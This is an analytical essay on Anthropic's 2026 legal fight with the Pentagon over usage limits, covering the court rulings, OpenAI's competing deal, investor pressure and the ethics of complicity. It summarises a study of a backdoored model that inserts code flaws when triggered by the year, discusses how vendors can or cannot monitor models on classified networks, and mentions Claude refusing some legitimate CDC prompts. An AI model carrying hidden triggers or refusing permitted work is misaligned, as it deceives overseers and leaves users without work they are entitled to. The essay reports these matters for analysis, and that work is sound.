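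Anthropic's rules were looser for the military than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting a weapon choose and attack people without a human decision.

The surveillance limit protected only Americans. If the US military had used Claude to sort through millions of foreigners' phone calls, like those Unit 8200 stored on Microsoft's servers, it might not have broken Anthropic's rule.

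### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

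Under such a clause, only the law limits the customer. Suppose an agency buys phone location records from a data broker and wants Claude to compile a file on everyone who has attended a protest in the past year. If the government's lawyers decide that this is legal, the clause allows it, but Anthropic's rule would still forbid it if it counted as mass surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

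Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

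Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then barred companies doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his order prohibited military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

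### Two laws and two designations

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from some or all defence work on security grounds. Hegseth issued two such designations against Anthropic in early March, each under a different law.

Congress passed one of these laws in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from tampering. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, secretly add an unwanted function to, or otherwise subvert such a system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition of the risk refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

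| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked it temporarily | 8 April: the judges left it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin found it unlawful | 25 September: the judges upheld it, 2–1 |

The Pentagon justified the designation under the 2010 law with a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced it. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. Whether Anthropic could do that depends on how the Pentagon runs the model.

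### What a vendor can see and change on a classified network

When Anthropic runs Claude on its own computers, it can read requests, block answers and close accounts. It can do none of these things on the Pentagon's systems, according to evidence that the government did not rebut. Anthropic gives the finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that resemble real military work, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Once the model is installed, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what anyone asks it.

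The installed model doesn't change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon would test the replacement before deciding whether to use it. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't block an answer.

Any vendor that only hands over a model is in much the same position, because it can monitor or change the model only if the customer gives the vendor's staff or software access to the network. The two limits were therefore promises in a contract that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. If an officer used Claude to help a drone pick targets without human approval, Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it.

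In his memo, Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. He later said he was referring to a comment an Anthropic executive had made to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he didn't object to the use.

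The government changed its account of the danger during the case. On 17 March Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". Lin concluded that the fear of a remote shutdown was "entirely unfounded".

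Concern about what Anthropic might have trained into the model beforehand was better founded. A model keeps its training wherever it is installed, so it can refuse a request without any signal from its vendor. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. An unexpected refusal during a battle could do much more harm.

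The government also feared undisclosed restrictions, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Research partly supports this argument. In 2024, Anthropic researchers and others trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 in a prompt would have missed it.

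But that danger exists with every vendor's models. The government conceded that Claude was technologically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that Anthropic was less trustworthy than its competitors, but nobody had produced evidence that the company had tampered with Claude or planned to.

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, but that the measures seemed intended to punish Anthropic. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed that it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

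Her ruling of 27 August went further and decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had stayed silent.

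Lin relied heavily on the government's words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it. Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

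It is harder to be sure that speech was the decisive reason. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the contract term and criticised it, so the government could have been reacting to either. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, and his condition was that Anthropic accept the clause, not that it keep quiet. Lin answered that the dispute was already in the newspapers by then, and that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk. Her argument is most convincing about the broadest measures. A fear of unreliable military software doesn't explain why the Treasury and the boot supplier had to stop using Claude.

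Lin also found that the government lacked a lawful basis for its actions. The 2010 law targets covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but she found no sign that Hegseth had done so. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government barred it from federal work.

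The March injunction (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to another vendor by lawful means, and the August ruling also left that option open. Neither gave Anthropic a right to keep its contract. The Pentagon may therefore drop a vendor that won't accept its terms, but it may not use the contract as a pretext for silencing a critic.

Lin ruled for the government on a few points. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers, because the company hadn't argued it fully enough. She also ruled for some agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. She did not decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, or whether a vendor has any right to control how the military uses a model it has bought.

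### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In the other case, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the court considered it. The judges refused on 8 April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

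At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Both ruled for the Pentagon in September. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make important operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the majority's view, the evidence supported the Pentagon's worry that Claude might prove unreliable, both because of the restrictions built into the model and because the two sides were still arguing over the contract. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

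Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. Lin could ask whether Anthropic was an adversary, but the definition the D.C. Circuit applied doesn't use that word. They also disagreed about retaliation, which the wording of the laws doesn't explain. Lin saw officials punishing a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a reasonable response to an unreliable supplier.

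Katsas's concern makes sense if it is about refusals that come from training, but much less if it is about Anthropic turning Claude off, given the evidence that Anthropic can't. The two disputed limits were contract terms, so removing them would not have made the installed model refuse less. Even if the Pentagon had signed the contract it wanted, it would still have had to test Claude for unexpected refusals.

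### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

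In San Francisco, the government appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After her August decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal again. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit decided against Anthropic in September.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. For example, a software company that makes maintenance tools for military aircraft and booking systems for hotels can use Claude only in the booking systems.

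In practice, a contractor might stop using Claude altogether, because keeping the model out of only part of its work takes effort and a mistake could lose it a defence contract. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Claude, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The lawful exclusion may therefore have some of the same effect as the unlawful order that Lin struck down.

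### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military use

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, because voters elected them and did not elect Amodei. If the law on surveillance is too loose, Congress can tighten it. If every supplier added its own moral rules, commanders would have to learn which software they could use for which lawful order. A company might also change its rules after the military had come to depend on its product.

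Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Under that arrangement, a commander with three minutes to respond to a swarm of drones might have had to reach an executive in San Francisco first. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but the arrangement would have made a military decision depend partly on a company's judgement. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

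The limits that Hegseth called a "veto" covered only Anthropic's product. The Pentagon could use other software for the two forbidden purposes, and Hegseth himself said that it had many other vendors. His objection would be much stronger if every leading vendor insisted on the same limits, because a few companies could then decide what the military did with the best AI.

Anthropic's argument about weapons is based on what it knows about its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a vendor that knows its product is unreliable for a particular use has a good reason not to sell it for that use. Even a model that correctly tells fighters from civilians 99.9% of the time would get about ten wrong if it assessed 10,000 people. A person who checks each case might catch some of those mistakes, but with no one checking, each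 could kill a civilian.

The Pentagon could reply that it routinely tests weapons and can judge reliability for itself. It knows less than Anthropic about how Claude fails, but more about the battlefield and how often tired soldiers make the same mistakes. This disagreement should narrow as both sides collect evidence, and Anthropic's objection would be much weaker if a later model proved reliable.

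Better models would make the surveillance problem worse. Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency that buys location records can assign analysts to track a few dozen people. With a capable model, it could track millions without breaking laws written when analysts were assumed to be scarce. Anthropic is probably right that the law has fallen behind, but that doesn't show that a company should supply the missing rules. Anthropic's stronger claim is that it can decline to take part, as a seller normally can.

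Carrying out the Defense Production Act threat would have taken away that choice. Hegseth didn't do so, and no court has decided whether the government can use the act to force a vendor to drop its usage policy. Others in the industry also felt threatened. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same kind of treatment as Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

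### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Hours after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work. It accepted wording that lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It also said the agreement ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. These stated limits sounded very similar to the ones Anthropic had refused to give up.

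OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons differ in who can change them. As OpenAI described the contract, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's main directive on these weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each target, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's limit would have applied even if the directive allowed the use.

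After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording under which its models would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new wording is closer to Anthropic's position, but an agency that collected many Americans' messages while collecting foreigners' messages might argue that it hadn't surveilled the Americans "intentionally".

OpenAI's general usage policy also covers surveillance and the use of force, but it doesn't settle what the Pentagon may do, because OpenAI can exempt a partner from certain rules.

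OpenAI said it would enforce its limits partly by providing its models only through the cloud, running its own safety software alongside them and having engineers with security clearances work with the Pentagon. In principle, a classifier on the classified network could flag or block a forbidden request, which Anthropic's software could not do. But the text alone may not reveal surveillance, as with Unit 8200's calls. A request to match names with addresses may look the same whether the names belong to foreign spies or American protesters.

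Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, which The Information reported and the district court's order cited. He was criticising a competitor on the day the government cut off his company, and he may not have known the full terms. But Anthropic's experience gives his doubts some support, because a vendor's safeguards on a classified network work only as far as the Pentagon allows.

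If OpenAI's safeguards can block requests, the Pentagon has given OpenAI more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had, which would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear of a vendor interfering during an operation. If the safeguards can't block requests, OpenAI depends on the Pentagon to keep its word, as Anthropic did, and the Pentagon can partly rewrite OpenAI's limits.

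## What restrictions cost and earn, and what investors ask for

Losing the Pentagon's business did little direct damage to Anthropic's sales. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, reported that the agreement was worth up to $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The agreement ran for two years, so its yearly share was closer to half a percent. The dispute put much larger sales to private companies at risk, but it also won Anthropic many new users. Other restrictions on customers can also both lose and make money.

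### What restrictions cost

The most obvious cost of restrictions is the lost revenue from customers a vendor turns away. Anthropic may have lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by excluding Chinese-controlled companies, probably more than the Pentagon would have paid it.

Conditions on use can also put off customers who are allowed to buy. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that slow for the company, and one of the problems he lists is the data retention that Anthropic required for Claude Fable. He also mentions unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip, so we can't tell how much retention mattered. But if it cost Anthropic only 1% of that quarter's revenue, the loss was $168 million, more than the Pentagon would have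 paid in a year.

Wrongly banning users costs a vendor little. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If all of those accounts had paid $20 a month and never returned, Anthropic would have lost about $10 million a year. That estimate leaves out mistaken bans that nobody appealed, and a business account can be worth far more than $20 a month. Most of the harm falls on users, such as the staff at Belo who lost their accounts for 15 hours. A vendor that cared only about profit would therefore have a fairly weak reason to reduce mistaken bans of individual users.

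Human review is also cheap for a large vendor. The 25,000 hours of reading in the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users would cost $1.25 million at $50 an hour. Classifiers can cost much more because they run on every request they cover. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and Anthropic estimates that the new version adds about 1%. For a vendor that spends $10 billion a year running its models, the difference would be almost $2.3 billion a year.

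A restriction can also provoke a government, as Anthropic's did. The cost of this is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how many private customers avoid a company the president has attacked. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year in March 2026. Sales to businesses made up about 80% of that, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. Losing 2% of those sales would have cost about $300 million a year, three times the yearly value of the contract.

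### What restrictions earn

Restrictions may save a vendor from lawsuits. NPR counted more than 30 cases filed by the end of August 2026 against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). On 2 September, people who were at the school in Tumbler Ridge during the attack filed 30 more. Most of the earlier cases involve ChatGPT, but it also has a very large number of users, so the count doesn't show that OpenAI's rules are worse than its competitors'.

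A rule protects a vendor from liability only if it prevents the harm or leads a court to find that the vendor took reasonable care. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, but the ban is now part of the case against the company.

The clearest evidence that restrictions can attract customers comes from the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores, and Anthropic said more people signed up on Monday 2 March than on any previous day. Its annualized revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks, but the dispute probably explains only a small part of that, because demand for its coding assistant was already growing fast. The new users were also mostly consumers, who bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, while the businesses that bring in the rest had more to fear from the government.

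Some observers think Anthropic benefits from warning people about its own products. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with cynics who call the warnings marketing. It points out that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release, then two months later sold the public Fable, a version with safeguards. Those events also fit a less cynical explanation, that Anthropic really wouldn't have sold the model without safeguards. If so, the safeguards made all of Fable's revenue possible.

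Checks on customers can also help a vendor comply with the law. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic presumably couldn't tell quickly enough which customers it was allowed to serve. A vendor that had already verified its customers' identities might have kept selling to most of them.

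### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Companies write these sections broadly because investors can sue if a company leaves out a risk it knew about. A warning in the filing therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought something could happen, but they may have considered it unlikely.

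Anthropic told investors that people could use its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", and that misuse in biology could do even more harm. It added that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If so, Anthropic can't relax its rules on weapons and rely on insurance instead.

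Anthropic also acknowledged that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its "ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It has made about $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their use quickly. A vendor in that position has a strong reason not to annoy a large customer by refusing a request or adding a condition.

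Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also warns that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It might face investigations, or worse treatment than its competitors when it bids for government contracts or seeks visas for its staff. Anthropic nevertheless told investors that it expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

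Warnings about government relations are fairly routine. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that SpaceX gave one too. SpaceX was worried about losing government business, but government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic mainly worries that official hostility will spread to private customers.

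Anthropic listed its own openness as a risk, warning that what it says about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Florida is already using OpenAI's statements in a similar way, comparing its safety claims with what ChatGPT allegedly did. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a vendor to publish less about its safeguards, even though customers and researchers need that information to judge those safeguards.

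Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite these warnings. In September, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) reported that the IPO was still likely to happen in 2026 despite growing public concern about AI safety. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers evidently thought the company was worth the price with its restrictions in place. They may have liked the restrictions, or thought they cost the company too little to matter.

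### Who controls Anthropic

Investors' opinions matter less at Anthropic than at most listed companies because of how it divides votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

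This status legally protects directors who refuse a profitable customer. Directors of ordinary Delaware companies already have similar protection, since courts let them turn down business if they honestly think it would hurt the company in the long run. Outsiders cannot enforce the purpose, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how the directors strike the balance. In a listed company, those shareholders need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a medium-sized fund could sue Anthropic, but a victim of misuse who owned no shares could not use this law.

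The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most of the board. Anthropic's seven founders control most other votes through a single special share.

| Class of share | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
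| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |

If a government offered Anthropic $5 billion a year to drop its limit on surveillance and Amodei refused, public shareholders who wanted the money couldn't outvote the founders, even if they all voted together. These shareholders also couldn't replace most of the directors, because the Trust chooses them. If Amodei accepted and the trustees objected, they could replace most of the board, and the new directors could dismiss him. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to ensuring good corporate governance than to judging AI safety.

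The structure therefore lets the founders keep Anthropic's restrictions even if shareholders object. The founders could also abandon the restrictions against shareholders' wishes, unless the trustees or enough employees resisted.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of Anthropic's public benefit duty. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing and expected the final score to be between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on how much control the founders had and whether the Trust kept its role. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the company's debut, which suggests that any discount for that duty was small compared with investors' enthusiasm for the business.

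### Anthropic's investors during the Pentagon dispute

In March 2026 Anthropic was still a private company, and its investors had to use persuasion. Amodei discussed the dispute with several of them, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration.

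Reuters' sources said these investors supported the company but wanted a settlement, mainly to stop the government from banning Claude at every Pentagon contractor. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials he should have cultivated, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Some investors thought he couldn't give in even if he wanted to, because doing so would alienate employees and the consumers his stance had drawn to Claude.

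Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its limits but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. He expected losing "just one contract" to do the business little harm. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help Anthropic overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

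Six people are a small sample of more than 270 investors, and the ones who gave their names ran small firms. The largest backers said almost nothing in public. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but it also sells cloud services to the Pentagon and had that relationship to protect. But silence didn't always mean disapproval. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make things worse.

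Some of the backers did act through a trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Nvidia. On 4 March the council wrote to Hegseth to express concern about using a supply-chain risk designation in a contract dispute. It didn't name Anthropic or defend the company's two limits, so all its members could agree with the letter whatever they thought about autonomous weapons.

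The designation went ahead, and Anthropic kept its limits. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion shortly before the dispute, and by November it was worth about four times that. Anyone who sold in March out of fear of the Pentagon missed a large gain. The increase doesn't prove that the refusal was good for business, because Anthropic might have been worth even more if it had signed.

### The motive alleged against OpenAI

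The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI didn't call the police about a dangerous user partly because it wanted to protect a planned share sale. The 30 complaints filed in September make a broader claim, that executives put the company's image ahead of public safety, according to MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI says the case didn't meet its test for a referral to the police.

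The timing makes the narrower claim harder to believe. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, four months before it completed the restructuring that cleared the way for a stock market listing. Police referrals are also normally private, so one more would have been unlikely to frighten investors.

A general worry about image is a more plausible commercial reason for OpenAI's silence than concern about a share sale. Users might have been alarmed to learn that staff read their conversations and passed some to the police. If OpenAI had referred this user, it might also have felt bound to refer many others like her.

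OpenAI's internal records from June 2025 could settle much of this, since they should show whether communications or finance staff took part in the decision and whether anyone mentioned publicity or investors. The company's decisions about other users would be just as useful. If during the same months it referred people whose conversations were no more alarming than hers, its written test can't explain why it didn't refer her. If it consistently declined to refer similar cases, its explanation is much more believable. The chat logs that the court ordered released can't show what executives were thinking.

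### The Grok image scandal

Elon Musk's company xAI is a test case for what happens to a vendor with looser rules. In late December 2025, users of his social network X discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to make them look almost naked. Anyone could request such a picture in a public reply, and Grok would post it there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

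Users had been using Grok to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and on 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this turned the abuse into a paid feature, although it also meant X had payment details for anyone who made such a picture. Within a week the company said it would stop Grok from making these edits. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened another later that month.

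Investors don't appear to have demanded any of this. On 6 January, while the images were spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. In February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX went public in June, raising $75 billion.

These deals are weaker evidence that investors were indifferent than they look. The investors in the January round had probably agreed to its terms before the scandal became widely known. Musk controlled both companies in the February deal, so no independent buyer set the price. People who bought SpaceX shares in June were mostly paying for rockets and satellites. But no large investor is known to have pulled out over the images, and xAI tightened its rules only after governments began to threaten it.

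### Which way investor pressure runs

Shareholders can publicly ask for stricter rules by proposing resolutions. In 2025, a human rights proposal at Microsoft asked only for a report but still lost, with 26.34% of the vote.

A resolution like that would do worse at Anthropic. If it won the same share of the votes that the founders don't control, it would get about 13% of the total vote. Shareholders there will have to rely mostly on lawsuits, private conversations and the threat of selling their shares.

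The case for loose rules is strongest for an investor who plans to sell soon. Suppose relaxing a rule would earn a vendor an extra $200 million a year but create a 2% chance each year of a scandal that costs it $15 billion. The expected cost is 0.02 × $15 billion, or $300 million a year, so the vendor should keep the rule. If the scandal would cost only $5 billion, the expected cost is $100 million a year, and relaxing the rule pays.

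An investor who sells after three months may prefer the looser rule in both cases, because the extra revenue comes immediately and the costs come later. In Tumbler Ridge, the attack came eight months after the ban, and the lawsuits came later still. Whoever buys the shares should pay less if they know the vendor is taking such risks, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes enough about its bans for investors to tell whether a vendor has been careful or just lucky.

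Investors can see a vendor's restrictions more easily when it advertises them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post about Anthropic, argues that customers pay for visible safety, while the company has loosened its commitment to pause development if its models become too dangerous, and has done so faster as its valuation rose. Competition also increased over that period, so investors may not have been the cause. A pause would also restrict Anthropic itself, and would cost it far more than most rules for customers do. Still, the argument suggests that a well-publicized ban on autonomous weapons that costs half a percent of revenue is much easier to defend to investors than a little-noticed condition, such as data retention, that irritates every bank.

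Even a patient investor who knew all the risks might want weaker rules than the public would, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. A pandemic started with the help of a chatbot could do several times more damage than the $1.5 trillion that Anthropic was worth in November, and the victims would bear the rest. Investors therefore have the least reason to care about harm beyond the company's value, which is also the harm that Anthropic says insurers may be unable to cover.

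Chakravorti also complains that the filing treats harm to other people as a risk only where it might cost Anthropic money. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products do to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but he says its disclosures describe effort instead of results.

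## Whether a vendor should judge its customers' uses

Some philosophers hold sellers partly responsible for what their customers do, so a vendor that ignores how customers use its models may itself be doing wrong. Critics of restrictions object to private companies having so much power over their users and searching private conversations to exercise it.

### Complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, would call you complicit if you handed Sam a match knowing that he would use it to kill someone, even if you didn't want anyone to die and had no part in his plan. On their account, you are complicit if you contribute voluntarily and you know, or should know, that you are contributing and that what Sam is doing is wrong. The philosopher Christopher Kutz instead ties complicity to an intention to take part in a joint action, which a vendor that wants only its fee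 would seldom have.

Lepora and Goodin hold that someone who is complicit has "a case to answer", and may have a good answer. Lepora is a doctor who has worked with Médecins Sans Frontières. A review of their book, *On Complicity and Compromise, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, describes how a young soldier in a war-torn country asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer might have spared a victim an infection, but it was also practical advice to a man who might go on to rape someone.

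Complicity also comes in degrees. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the seller acted freely and what it knew or should have known. The seller's contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, which is the total probability of the ways the wrong might happen that need the seller's help, divided by the total probability of all the ways it might happen.

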